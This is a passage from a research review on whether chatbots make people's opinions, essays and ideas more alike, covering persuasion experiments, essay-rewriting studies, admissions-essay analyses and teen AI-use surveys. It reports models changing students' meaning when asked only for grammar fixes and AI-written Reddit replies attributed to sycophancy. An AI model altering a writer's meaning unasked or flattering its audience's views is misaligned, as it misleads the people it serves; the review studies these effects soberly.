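How much of the effect persists depends partly on the measure. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of the chatbot's effect remained when they averaged three questions. On a single question, scored by whether people supported the policy at all, the effect fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so 38% remained. The effect of the teacher's video persisted about as well as the chatbot's, with 56% remaining on the three-question average, so this comparison gives no sign that opinions persist longer because they came from an AI.

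The longest follow-up gives the least precise estimate. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), so anywhere from about 3% to 26% of it could remain. The researchers hadn't planned this follow-up in advance. Even so, the effect seems to fade more slowly after the first few weeks, because losing 60% every month would leave only about 1% after five months.

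People who had just talked to an AI fundraiser gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect a difference. A shift in what people do may therefore fade faster than a shift in what they say they think, although people who had already given might also have felt that they had done their part.

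## Experiments on whether AI help makes essays and ideas more alike

Persuasion experiments usually measure how far the average opinion moved. To look for convergence, researchers have to compare people with one another, and most have compared people's essays and ideas rather than their beliefs. The main reason to expect convergence is that language models resemble each other. Companies train them on overlapping text, some of it written by other models, and then tune them to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. A class that uses five different chatbots could therefore get much less variety than it would from five human authors.

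### How similar the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) selected 100 requests that people had made to a chatbot, all with no single right answer. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times and measured how similar the answers were in meaning.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Alibaba models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to advertise a phone case.

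Raising the temperature, the setting for randomness, didn't solve the problem. Suppose a model has written "Time is a" and gives "river" a 90% probability of coming next and "thief" 10%. At a temperature of 2, "river" still has a 75% probability. That temperature also makes unlikely words more common in the rest of the text, so the answer may turn into nonsense before it becomes original. Jiang and colleagues therefore combined a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which rules out words far less likely than the top choice. Even then, 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8.

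Jiang and colleagues do not establish the cause, but another of their results suggests that tuning contributes. They had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same request, then compared these ratings with the scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training. The scores matched the ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. A reward model that scores one of several equally good answers higher than the rest would train a chatbot to keep giving that answer.

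Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the similarity figures overstate the convergence. Jiang's team had given a baseline of only 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, but answers to the same request resemble each other whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models, looking only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs had a similarity above about 0.7, and 20 to 32% were above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

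The study's best-known example, metaphors about time, is less typical than it looks. Jiang's team reported that these metaphors fell into two groups, with time as a river or as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label the answers, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving, which is even more concentrated than Jiang's team described. But time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried with newer models.

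People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a class without AI might often make the same comparison. Schaeffer's team tried to find out by collecting people's answers online, but gave up because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Wenger and Kenett did compare people with chatbots, giving the same verbal creativity tests to 22 chatbots and 102 people. A single chatbot did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but the chatbots' answers were much more alike than the people's.

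### What happens when people write with a model

People can reject or rewrite a model's suggestions, so similar output from models doesn't necessarily make their work more alike. Padmakumar and He tested this in 2023 by having people write argumentative essays without help, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a model tuned on human ratings. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with the basic model, which again suggests that tuning matters. The text people wrote themselves was as varied as before, so the added similarity came mainly from InstructGPT's text.

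Later experiments tested ideas as well as finished text. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, offered some writers story ideas from a model. Readers judged these writers' short stories more creative than those written without AI ideas, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models*, had 36 people produce 1,271 ideas, half the time with ChatGPT and half with a creativity tool that didn't use AI. Different people's ideas were more alike when they used ChatGPT, although the ideas each person produced were no more alike than with the other tool. A student who gets varied suggestions may therefore not realize that classmates are getting similar ones.

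Two reviews have pooled such experiments. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies that compared people working with and without AI. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of their review, reports a small but statistically significant average effect (d = 0.334). The result held in several alternative analyses, and publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results) didn't explain it.

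An earlier review of 28 studies with 8,214 participants, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger effect. People with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks (0.27 on a scale similar to Cohen's d), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). The newer review is probably the better guide because it was designed to study convergence and could include later experiments. Still, the gap between 0.33 and 0.86 shows how much the average depends on which studies it includes.

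The task explains some of the variation. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the strongest convergence when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker convergence in freer exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer good answers, so more people may accept the model's first suggestions. Many school assignments pose defined problems, although students working without AI will also give many of the same answers.

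### Student essays rewritten by a model

Inoshita and colleagues' experiment shows in more detail how AI can change the structure of essays. GPT-5-mini rewrote student essays about the advantages of car-free cities or whether the U.S. Electoral College works, and GPT-5 scored them. Students did not choose which changes to keep. The experiment used three prompts. One asked only for an improved essay, another asked for a stronger argument with counterarguments and rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs, and the third told the model to rewrite the essay in its own way.

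The table shows how much the variance of each score changed. A minus sign means that the essays became more alike.

| Feature | "Improve this essay" | Specific instructions | "Rewrite in your own way" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Number and integration of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
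| Movement between general claims and examples | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The increases are less reliable than the fall in cohesion, which occurred on both topics. Viewpoints became more varied only in the essays on the Electoral College. Movement between general claims and examples became more varied in the essays on cars but slightly less varied in those on the Electoral College.

Inoshita and colleagues put most weight on the reversal in depth of argument, and conclude that convergence depends on how people use AI and isn't built into the technology. The reversal appeared on both topics, and it makes sense that a model asked to strengthen an argument would deepen some drafts more than others. However, the scores measure how many layers of reasoning an essay has, not which reasons it gives. The variance in depth could have risen even if GPT-5-mini had added the same counterargument to hundreds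 of essays. Checking this would require listing the counterarguments in the rewritten essays and counting how often each one appears.

The scoring is another weakness. GPT-5 scored each essay three times, and its scores were fairly consistent, but that doesn't show that teachers would agree with them. Inoshita and colleagues say future work should compare the scores with those of human experts.

The researchers also found that the rewritten essays were closer in structure to essays GPT-5-mini had written from scratch than to the students' originals. This could mean that the model replaced the students' way of arguing with its own. But the originals had low scores, and a good human editor might have made similar changes. The researchers had no human-revised essays for comparison, so they couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

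### Comparing the model with human revision

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compares students' revisions of their essays with revisions by AI models. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays on self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers later gave the same drafts and feedback to three models. The models changed the essays' meaning more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction, often towards supporting self-driving cars, while the students' changes were small and went in many directions.

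This happened to some extent even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country wouldn't be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. A student who skims the corrected version could hand in a conclusion that isn't quite their own.

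Essays can all shift in the same direction without becoming more alike, though, just as a class whose ratings all rise by half a point is no more alike than before. The researchers also describe the model-edited essays as less diverse, based on maps where those essays cluster together. But such maps reduce hundreds of dimensions to two, and in Schaeffer and colleagues' data on metaphors, a two-dimensional map captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. Comparing the essays' average similarity before and after revision would be a more direct test.

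### Who chose to rely on AI

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that heavy users of AI wrote more neutral essays about money and happiness in a separate experiment with 100 U.S. adults. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini and had the other 45 write alone, but they didn't assign anyone to heavy use. Of those with access, 28 had the model write less than 40% of their essay, if any, and the other 27 relied on it more.

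People without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let the model write. If so, their essays would have been more neutral anyway, and the model would have caused only part of the difference. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though the effect would probably look smaller because half of those with access barely used it.

The 68.9% increase in neutral essays is relative, not a rise of 68.9 percentage points. If 30% of the unaided essays were neutral (an invented figure), the share among heavy users would be about 51%.

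Heavy users' essays were also more alike in meaning, while light users' essays varied about as much as those written alone. Compared with people who wrote alone, heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. If students feel the same way, a loss of individuality may not make them use AI less.

### Writers in India and the United States

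In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about cultural topics, some with AI suggestions and some without. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more Western, and they saved the American participants more effort than the Indian ones. Nobody had asked for a Western style, so this is a latent bias of the model.

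A study that only compares students at the same school could miss this kind of convergence. If all the students in an Indian class adopt the same few American habits, their essays may become more like American students' essays while still differing from each other about as much as before.

### Whether people stay more alike without AI

If convergence comes only from the words a model supplies, it should disappear once people stop using the model. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 61 college students, aged 22 on average, who did two creative tasks a day for a week. They listed unusual uses for an everyday object in three minutes and solved a product-design problem, such as proposing new functions for virtual-reality glasses. All worked alone on the first and last days. On the five days in between, 31 used ChatGPT and 30 continued alone. A month later,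 everyone listed uses for a sponge without ChatGPT.

On the first day, the average similarity of the students' responses was about the same in both groups (0.35 and 0.36). While one group used ChatGPT, its daily average peaked at 0.59, compared with 0.48 in the other group. A month later, the former ChatGPT users' ideas were still more alike (0.39 against 0.33).

The ChatGPT group had also produced more novel and useful ideas while using it, but Liu and colleagues report that this advantage had disappeared by the last day of the week. Students may have remembered the kinds of answers ChatGPT gives without getting better at the task. Some could also have secretly used ChatGPT for the follow-up, which was a survey rather than a lab session. But then their ideas should have been clearly better as well as more alike, and Liu and colleagues say they weren't clearly better.

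The result still needs replication. The follow-up used a single object, and a few students who all thought of cleaning could have raised the average similarity. Liu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 or less, but this is too low if their test treated the 465 possible pairs among 31 students as independent. The paper is also inconsistent in places. For example, the text says that the groups didn't differ on any measure of creativity on the last day, but one table lists a significant difference in the usefulness of their solutions.

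*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) is better known but provides less evidence about lasting convergence. The researchers had 54 people, mostly students, write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or without either, and recorded their brain activity. Essays written with ChatGPT varied less within each topic. In a final session, people who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and people who had been writing unaided used ChatGPT. Only 18 people took part in that session, so there were only a handful of essays for each direction of the switch. Critics have also objected to how the team analyzed and reported the brain recordings. Even if ChatGPT users did have lower brain activity, that wouldn't show that their ideas had become more alike.

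De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that convergence carries over to later tasks, but that analysis relied on only a few studies, and they told Dolan the evidence is preliminary. In the trial at Middlebury College, however, students who had used AI wrote essays a week later that were no more alike than other students' essays. Both results could be right if people remember short, reusable ideas more easily than they pick up a way of arguing.

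### Why the amount of AI text matters so much

Essays may not become more alike in proportion to AI use. Suppose, using invented figures, that two student-written essays have an average similarity of 0.70 and two AI-written essays have 0.85. A student-written essay and an AI-written one are likely to differ in style, so suppose those pairs average 0.65. The class average then depends on how many students let AI write their essays.

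| Students who let AI write | Average similarity of the class |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 |
| A quarter | 0.69 |
| Half | 0.71 |
| Nine in ten | 0.81 |

When a quarter of the class uses AI this way, only about 6% of the pairs consist of two AI essays, while 38% are mixed, and the average similarity falls slightly. When nine in ten students do, 81% of the pairs are two AI essays, and the class has clearly converged. An experiment with moderate use, such as the Middlebury trial, can therefore find no effect even if wider use would later lead to strong convergence.

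Results also depend on how variety is measured. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request for a metaphor, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. The variety of the answers more than tripled on one measure based on vectors. The most common idea's share of the answers that the labeling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives rare ones less weight, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance.

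Researchers who measure wording could conclude that AI makes writing more varied, while those who count ideas find little change or less variety. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues propose in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that both happen at once in college admissions essays.

### Whether better essays are worth some sameness

Some convergence is what teaching aims for. If every student learns to connect paragraphs properly, their essays will become more alike in that respect. In Inoshita and colleagues' data, most of the fall in the variance of cohesion came from weaker essays catching up. When the model was told only to improve the essays, the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12.

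The results for originality of structure are less encouraging. The average score of the 34 essays with the most original structures fell from 2.86 to 2.05, while that of the 505 least original rose from 1.00 to 1.72. So the model improved formulaic essays but made unusual ones more conventional. A teacher who looked only at average scores would see an improvement, because far more essays started at the bottom than at the top.

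Inoshita and colleagues suggest allowing AI for assignments that practice cohesion and restricting it where originality matters. The restriction follows from their results, but allowing AI for cohesion assignments is doubtful advice because a student who has AI connect the paragraphs gets no practice in connecting them. Their experiment shows that a model can raise the quality of a text, but not that the student would write the next one better. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the gain in quality ended when the students lost access to ChatGPT.

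Even when AI help improves each writer's work, the group can end up with fewer different ideas. Suppose 30 students each bring one idea to a class discussion, drawn from 20 equally likely ones. On average, the class will hear about 16 different ideas. If a chatbot leads half of the students to choose the same idea, and the other ideas remain equally likely, the class will hear only 11 or 12. This may be worthwhile if the popular idea is much better than the others and the class needs just one solution, but not if the point is to compare different views. No student can see the loss in their own work, and each has a reason to keep using the chatbot.

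Schools may be able to avoid part of the trade-off by having students write down their own ideas before opening a chatbot, or ask it for objections to a draft instead of a new version. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* gives this some support, since light users' essays stayed about as varied as those written without AI. However, these users chose to use AI lightly, and people who like working out their own ideas may write distinctive essays with or without a chatbot. An experiment that randomly assigned students to different ways of using AI could test whether the way they use it affects how varied their essays are.

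## Student writing before and after ChatGPT

In most experiments on convergence, participants had little at stake in what they wrote, and the researchers decided who could use AI. Other studies have compared large collections of real writing from before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. These are natural experiments, in which an outside event creates the comparison instead of random assignment. They cover work that students submitted for a grade or a university application, including work written with AI that students wouldn't admit to using. But the researchers can't see who used AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the difference.

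### Personal statements by 372,793 college applicants

Moon and colleagues compared personal statements, which are short essays about oneself, from applicants to four U.S. universities. Most people who write them are 17 or 18. Applicants have a strong reason to be distinctive, and the rules prohibited AI, so convergence would be especially unwelcome here. The researchers measured variety at three levels.

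| Level | What the measure captures | After ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word | Variety of the words in an essay | Rose |
| Sentence | Variety of the ideas within an essay | Fell |
| Document | How distinct an essay is from other people's | Fell |

Suppose a student writes about her grandmother's garden, and her sentences move from tomatoes to emigration to a failed chemistry project. If each sentence is represented as a vector based on its meaning, those vectors are far apart. A chatbot revising the essay might replace three uses of "hard" with "arduous", "grueling" and "formidable", and bring each paragraph back to resilience. These changes would make her vocabulary more varied but her sentences more similar in meaning. If a thousand other essays also come back to resilience, hers would become more similar to those too.

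Less variety within an essay isn't necessarily bad, because sticking to the point also makes sentences closer in meaning. The drop in variety between essays is more worrying, because universities ask for these statements partly to tell applicants apart.

The paper's abstract gives the direction of each change but not its size, which could be trivial. There are so many essays that, if half of the applicants wrote after ChatGPT's release, a difference of less than 0.01 standard deviations would be statistically significant.

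The pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The first version of the paper, *Impersonal Statements*, reported a preregistered analysis of 83,160 applicants, and the pattern held as the researchers added more universities. However, all four universities recruit in the same country and on the same calendar, so a national change in admissions could have affected all of them.

Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments. According to To Vima, a Greek newspaper, students uploaded admissions essays from before 2022, then used AI to revise them or to write new ones. Both methods made the wording more varied, the ideas less varied, and the essays more alike, though revised essays stayed more distinct than new ones. Some participants were applicants from the main study. These experiments show that AI can cause all three changes, but not how much of the change in real essays it caused.

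Readers seem to have mistaken varied vocabulary for originality. The rise in word variety explained why raters judged the later essays more creative, and it outweighed the loss of variety in ideas. Raters made the same mistake when they considered many essays together, even though repeated ideas should have been easier to spot that way. This could matter for admissions. Georgetown University's *Creativity in Admissions* reports that applicants whose essays scored higher on a computer measure of creativity later earned better college grades. That link might weaken if applicants can get the vocabulary from a chatbot.

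### Which applicants changed most

The changes were widespread but strongest among racial and linguistic minorities, according to *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*, an earlier version of the paper. This may be because these applicants used AI more, or because their essays had differed more from the rest to begin with and so had more room to become similar.

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the first explanation, though it compared applicants by income. Lee and colleagues analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective U.S. university from 2020 to 2024 and estimated how much of each essay resembled AI writing. In the 2024 admissions cycle, the average was about 10% for applicants who received a fee waiver because of financial need and 8% for the others. They suggest that chatbots replaced the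 tutors and essay coaches that richer families can pay for.

The detector gave estimates of 3 to 5% even before students could have used ChatGPT, so it makes mistakes, and the real rise was only about five percentage points. In 2024, about 40% of essays showed no sign of AI. Only about a fifth of applicants were in the group with the most AI-like text, where the estimate was above 13%. Both essays would come from that group in about 4% of all pairs. If the four universities in Moon's study had similar applicants, AI-written text alone could have made the whole pool of essays only slightly more alike that year.

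AI could have had more influence than these figures suggest, because the detector was trained to recognize essays that GPT-4o had written from scratch. It would probably miss an essay if a chatbot supplied the topic but the student wrote every word. Such essays may be common, since Petrova (2026), in *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint*, reports that students in college writing classes mainly used AI for brainstorming and research.

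Applicants whose essays had more AI-like text were less likely to be admitted, even among applicants with similar grades and test scores. When an estimated 13% of the text was AI-like, the odds of admission were about 11% lower for applicants who paid the application fee and 22% lower for those with a fee waiver. These results may not contradict the higher creativity ratings in Moon's study, because admissions staff read the whole application, and students who were weaker in ways the data don't record may have relied on AI more.

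Some of this convergence could be fair. *Bridging Language Barriers* (2025) examined more than a million abstracts of research papers and found that native and nonnative English speakers became more alike in the variety of their vocabulary after ChatGPT's release. A nonnative speaker who gets help with vocabulary loses little worth preserving. The convergence in personal statements would be harder to defend if minority applicants lost their choice of subject.

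### What else changed for applicants

The U.S. Supreme Court's June 2023 ruling against the use of race in admissions is probably the most serious rival explanation for Moon and colleagues' results. The ruling said applicants could still write about how race had affected their lives. Lee and colleagues count essays due in January 2023 as written before ChatGPT, because it was only a month old and hard to access. On that view, the first admissions cycle with widespread AI use was also the first after the ruling. If the ruling led many minority applicants to write about race or hardship, their essays would have become more alike without any AI, and would have changed more than other applicants' essays, as Moon and colleagues found.

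The ruling explains the rest of the pattern less well. It gave most white applicants no obvious reason to change their essays, yet the trends were widespread. It is also unclear why the ruling would have made everyone's vocabulary more varied. In the experiments, AI alone produced the same combination of more varied words and less varied ideas.

Colleges also added essay questions about identity and background after the ruling, mostly among the extra questions that individual colleges ask. The Common Application, a form that many U.S. colleges accept, kept its main essay questions the same in 2022–23 and 2023–24, so a study of answers to those questions would avoid this problem. By October 2025, top colleges were removing questions about identity (Bloomberg Government, *Top Colleges Remove Identity-Focused Essays After Trump Attacks*, 2025). If the questions had caused the convergence, essays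 should have become more varied again after their removal.

Many colleges stopped requiring admissions tests during the pandemic, which may have changed who applied. A broader mix of applicants would probably make essays more varied, but it could also bring in more people who follow the same online advice. The experiments are less affected by this change than the comparison between years, because they compared AI-assisted essays with essays the students had written earlier.

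Student writing might also have been growing less varied before ChatGPT. *Mapping Collective Cynicism* (2025) found that viewpoints in student opinion articles at eight leading U.S. universities became less diverse between 2010 and 2024, and students had no chatbots for most of that period. At the university that Lee and colleagues studied, richer and poorer applicants' essays had been growing more alike in word length and vocabulary since 2020, and the trend sped up after 2023.

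The abstract of *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays* says that the researchers excluded two of these explanations, earlier trends and effects of the pandemic. Neither that abstract nor the newest version's mentions the ruling or changes in essay questions or test rules. Comparing applicants within the same year would be a useful further test. If AI caused the convergence, essays with more signs of AI should be more alike than other essays written under the same rules.

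### Ten years of psychology reports

A study at the University of Warwick in England examined coursework, which is not subject to admissions rules. It covered 4,820 research reports, totalling 17 million words, that 2,000 psychology undergraduates wrote between 2016 and 2025. After 2022, the reports became more formal and their vocabulary more varied, by more than expected from earlier trends. They also became more positive in tone, whatever the topic and whether or not the student's results were statistically significant.

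To check whether AI could be responsible, the researchers had GPT models rewrite reports from before ChatGPT. The rewritten versions were closer to the later reports in style and tone, according to the study's preprint, *Style, Sentiment, and Quality of Undergraduate Writing in the AI Era*. Words associated with ChatGPT, such as "delve", became more common until 2024, then fell sharply in 2025. Students may have learned to remove them, which would make counting such words increasingly underestimate AI use. Asking students would have been even less reliable, since none disclosed using AI despite clear guidelines.

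Grades and examiners' feedback didn't change. *Positive & Polished* (2025), the University of Warwick's press release on the study, suggests that examiners still reward reasoning and argument above style. Examiners may instead have got used to polished prose and raised their expectations, or they may aim for a similar spread of grades each year. Stable grades therefore can't show that students reasoned as well as before.

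The Warwick results show that the average report changed, but they don't establish that reports became more alike. The researchers raise homogenization as a concern, but testing for it would require comparing how much formality and tone varied among reports in each year.

### Why style could converge while meaning stays the same

In the *Nature Human Behaviour* study of more than 880,000 texts, Sourati's team measured how much writing varied between people. The texts included Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers, political speeches, and essays by students and others, so most of the writers were probably not students. Differences in the complexity of people's writing began to shrink around November 2022. *Remembering the human* (Newcomb, 2026), an article from the team's university, reports that creative writing on Reddit lost the most variety, followed by academic abstracts. News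 articles lost less, perhaps because newsrooms already enforce a house style.

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) reports that the team found both a sharp drop when ChatGPT came out and a further decline as AI use grew. The gradual decline is easier to attribute to AI, because few people could have been using ChatGPT heavily in its first weeks. The applicants in Lee's study showed no clear increase in AI text until the following year, though Reddit users may have been quicker to try ChatGPT.

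When the researchers had models rewrite people's texts, the texts became more alike in their use of "I" and "we", conversational phrases and emotional language. Nature Asia reports that computer models were then six percentage points less accurate at identifying the writers' personal characteristics. The rewritten texts also sounded less empathic and more like the work of someone older, male and politically liberal. So a model could make a student sound more liberal without changing the student's argument.

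Sourati's team compared each text with its own rewrite and found that the rewriting mostly preserved meaning. This can be consistent with Moon and colleagues' finding that ideas converged across different people's essays, because small changes in meaning can make texts more alike if they are all in the same direction.

For example, two essays with a similarity of 0.70 have vectors about 46 degrees apart. Suppose a chatbot turns each vector 5 degrees towards the other. The similarity between the essays rises to 0.81, even though each rewrite has a similarity of 0.996 to its original, far above the 0.95 that 87% of the rewrites in Sourati's study exceeded. Real rewrites wouldn't move straight towards each other, so the rise would be smaller, but high similarity to the originals doesn't rule it out. Sourati's team could check by measuring how similar the texts were to one another before and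 after rewriting. A rewrite can also be very similar to its original but lose something that matters to the writer, such as the dropped "perhaps" in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*.

The results on style are easier to reconcile. Moon and colleagues found more varied words in each essay, while Sourati's team found smaller differences between writers. Both will happen if people who used to write plainly adopt the richer vocabulary that other writers already used.

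Genre probably explains some of the remaining difference. Applicants have to choose a story to tell, and a chatbot can suggest the same few stories to thousands of them. Sourati's team gave its models finished texts, so the writers had already chosen what to say. Moon's experiments support this explanation, since revised essays stayed more distinct than those AI wrote from scratch. But even revision made essays less distinct, and Sourati's models had a similar task. The choice of comparison therefore seems to matter more than genre.

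The populations also differ, and linguistic minorities changed most in Moon's study. Neither set of results shows whether the same would happen if, for example, adult Reddit users wrote personal statements.

### Political comments on Reddit

Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, report that people's political opinions are diverging, even if their writing is converging. They analyzed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 users of Reddit's largest political forum, covering the three months before and after ChatGPT's release and the same months a year earlier. The users were anonymous, and there is no way to tell which of them were students.

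The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party's members of Congress use more than the other's. For instance, Republicans tend to say "death tax" and Democrats "estate tax". After ChatGPT's release, liberal users became more liberal and conservative users became more conservative, compared with the previous year. Wang and colleagues say the shift was enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side.

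However, the changes within each year, calculated from the paper's regression results, suggest a different explanation.

| Users | Change in the earlier year | Change in the ChatGPT year | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Conservative | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |

Both camps barely moved in the year ChatGPT came out. The difference between the years arises because they had moved towards the center a year earlier, as regression to the mean would produce. Wang and colleagues classified users by their comments from June to November 2021, and the earlier year's "before" period, September to November 2021, fell within those months. Some people counted as liberal only because they happened to use liberal phrases then, and their later comments would look more moderate. In the ChatGPT year, both the "before" and "after" periods came long after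 the classification, so this drift would have mostly ended.

The same problem could explain why the apparent effect was about four times larger among people who commented less. Wang and colleagues think these users relied more on ChatGPT, but users with few comments were also easier to misclassify. Tests with false release dates showed no similar polarization, which is evidence against a general trend as the cause but doesn't remove the overlap in dates.

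The study also compared human replies with replies that a detector flagged as AI-written. The flagged replies leaned further towards the side of the post they answered, which Wang and colleagues attribute to sycophancy. This is plausible, but a reply that repeats "death tax" to argue against the phrase would also score as conservative.

Comments also became less hostile, and this change did occur in the ChatGPT year. Polite AI-written replies may have contributed, as may the end of the midterm election campaign three weeks before ChatGPT's release. The study is weak evidence that ChatGPT made people's opinions diverge. It gives no sign that their opinions became more alike, though three months would have been very little time for that to happen.

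### What students and essay readers have noticed

Some people say they have already noticed students sounding more alike. According to Futurism, a Yale student told CNN in April 2026 that in seminars "everyone now kind of sounds the same", and described a classmate typing the professor's question into a chatbot. Will Geiger, who had read about 10,000 application essays before ChatGPT, told The Hechinger Report that after its release the same examples and words began to recur in different students' essays.

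This testimony comes from people who know what to look for, but they may remember earlier classes or essays as more varied than they were. It also covers what students say aloud, which the studies of written work leave out. Researchers could compare recordings of seminars from before and after 2022, or ask students in some seminars to prepare without AI and see whether they raise a wider range of points.

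## Surveys and experiments with children and teenagers

All the opinion experiments described so far tested adults. Even the young adults in Hong Kong whose moral judgments shifted were nearly 23 on average. The trials with school pupils recorded test scores or essay quality. The evidence on minors comes mostly from surveys and a few studies of trust. These can show how many young people use chatbots in ways that might influence their views, and how much they trust the answers, but not whether their views change.

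### How many students use AI

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed U.S. teenagers for the Pew Research Center in *How Teens Use and View AI*. Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) used a youth panel run by the research organization RAND for *More Students Use AI for Homework*. Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) polled undergraduates for the UK's Higher Education Policy Institute in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*. Two more U.S. surveys, both from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, are *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) and *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026).

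| Survey | Who answered | When | Use AI at all | Use it for schoolwork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 U.S. teens aged 13–17 | Sept.–Oct. 2025 | 64% (chatbots only) | 54% |
| Schwartz and Diliberti | 1,214 Americans aged 12–29 | Dec. 2025 | | 62% of students |
| Stephenson and Armstrong | 1,054 UK undergraduates | Dec. 2025 | 95% | 94% (assessed work) |
| Common Sense Media | 1,204 U.S. children aged 9–17 | March 2026 | 86% | About 73% |
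| Common Sense Media | 1,017 U.S. teens aged 13–17 | April–May 2026 | | 70% |

Growth in AI use probably explains some of the gap between 54% and 70%. According to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises as concerns grow* (2026), RAND's figure was only 48% in May 2025. But Common Sense Media also counted tools such as Grammarly, while Pew asked only about chatbots.

Heavy use is less common. In the Pew survey, 10% of teens did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and 45% did none of it that way. Heavy use was more common among poorer teens, at 20% in households earning under $30,000 compared with 7% in those earning $75,000 or more. If chatbots do influence opinions, poorer pupils may be influenced more.

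Few teens use the kind of AI tutor that researchers have tested. Of those who use AI for schoolwork, 68% use general tools such as ChatGPT and 14% use tutors such as Khanmigo. A quarter sometimes hand in an AI answer unchanged, and 45% use AI to brainstorm or get started. In the same survey, 38% agreed that they come up with fewer ideas of their own because AI is available. That fits the experiments on convergence, but it is only their impression. Many students also think AI harms their critical thinking, but as RAND's Heather Schwartz told Education Week (2026), "Just thinking it harms your critical thinking isn't proof".

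Common Sense Media's press release on this survey, *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026), makes a stronger claim than the data support. Its main evidence is that 63% of these teens get answers from AI, but that includes the 35% who correct or improve an answer using what they know. According to the release, the institute behind the survey gets some of its funding from makers of products it evaluates.

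Among UK undergraduates, 61% had used AI to explain concepts for assessed work and 49% to summarize an article. Only 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment, up from 3% two years earlier. IZA's *AI is changing higher education* (2025) reports that 91% of natural science majors at Middlebury College used AI for academic work, but only 49% of literature majors did. If other colleges are similar, students rely on AI least in some of the subjects that depend heavily on interpretation.

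When Common Sense Media asked children which AI they used most, 40% named ChatGPT and 24% named one of Google's tools. On those figures, two children picked at random would name the same company's AI only a little over a fifth of the time. But Jiang and colleagues found strong similarities between models from different companies, so children who use different products could still get much the same answer.

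### Homework, advice and news

Chatbot help with algebra homework doesn't expose pupils to opinions on issues such as immigration. Help with contested subjects can contain opinions, as with the slanted history summaries, and 48% of U.S. teens have used chatbots to research a topic for school. Pupils encounter opinions more directly when they ask about news, politics or personal problems, but fewer of them do so.

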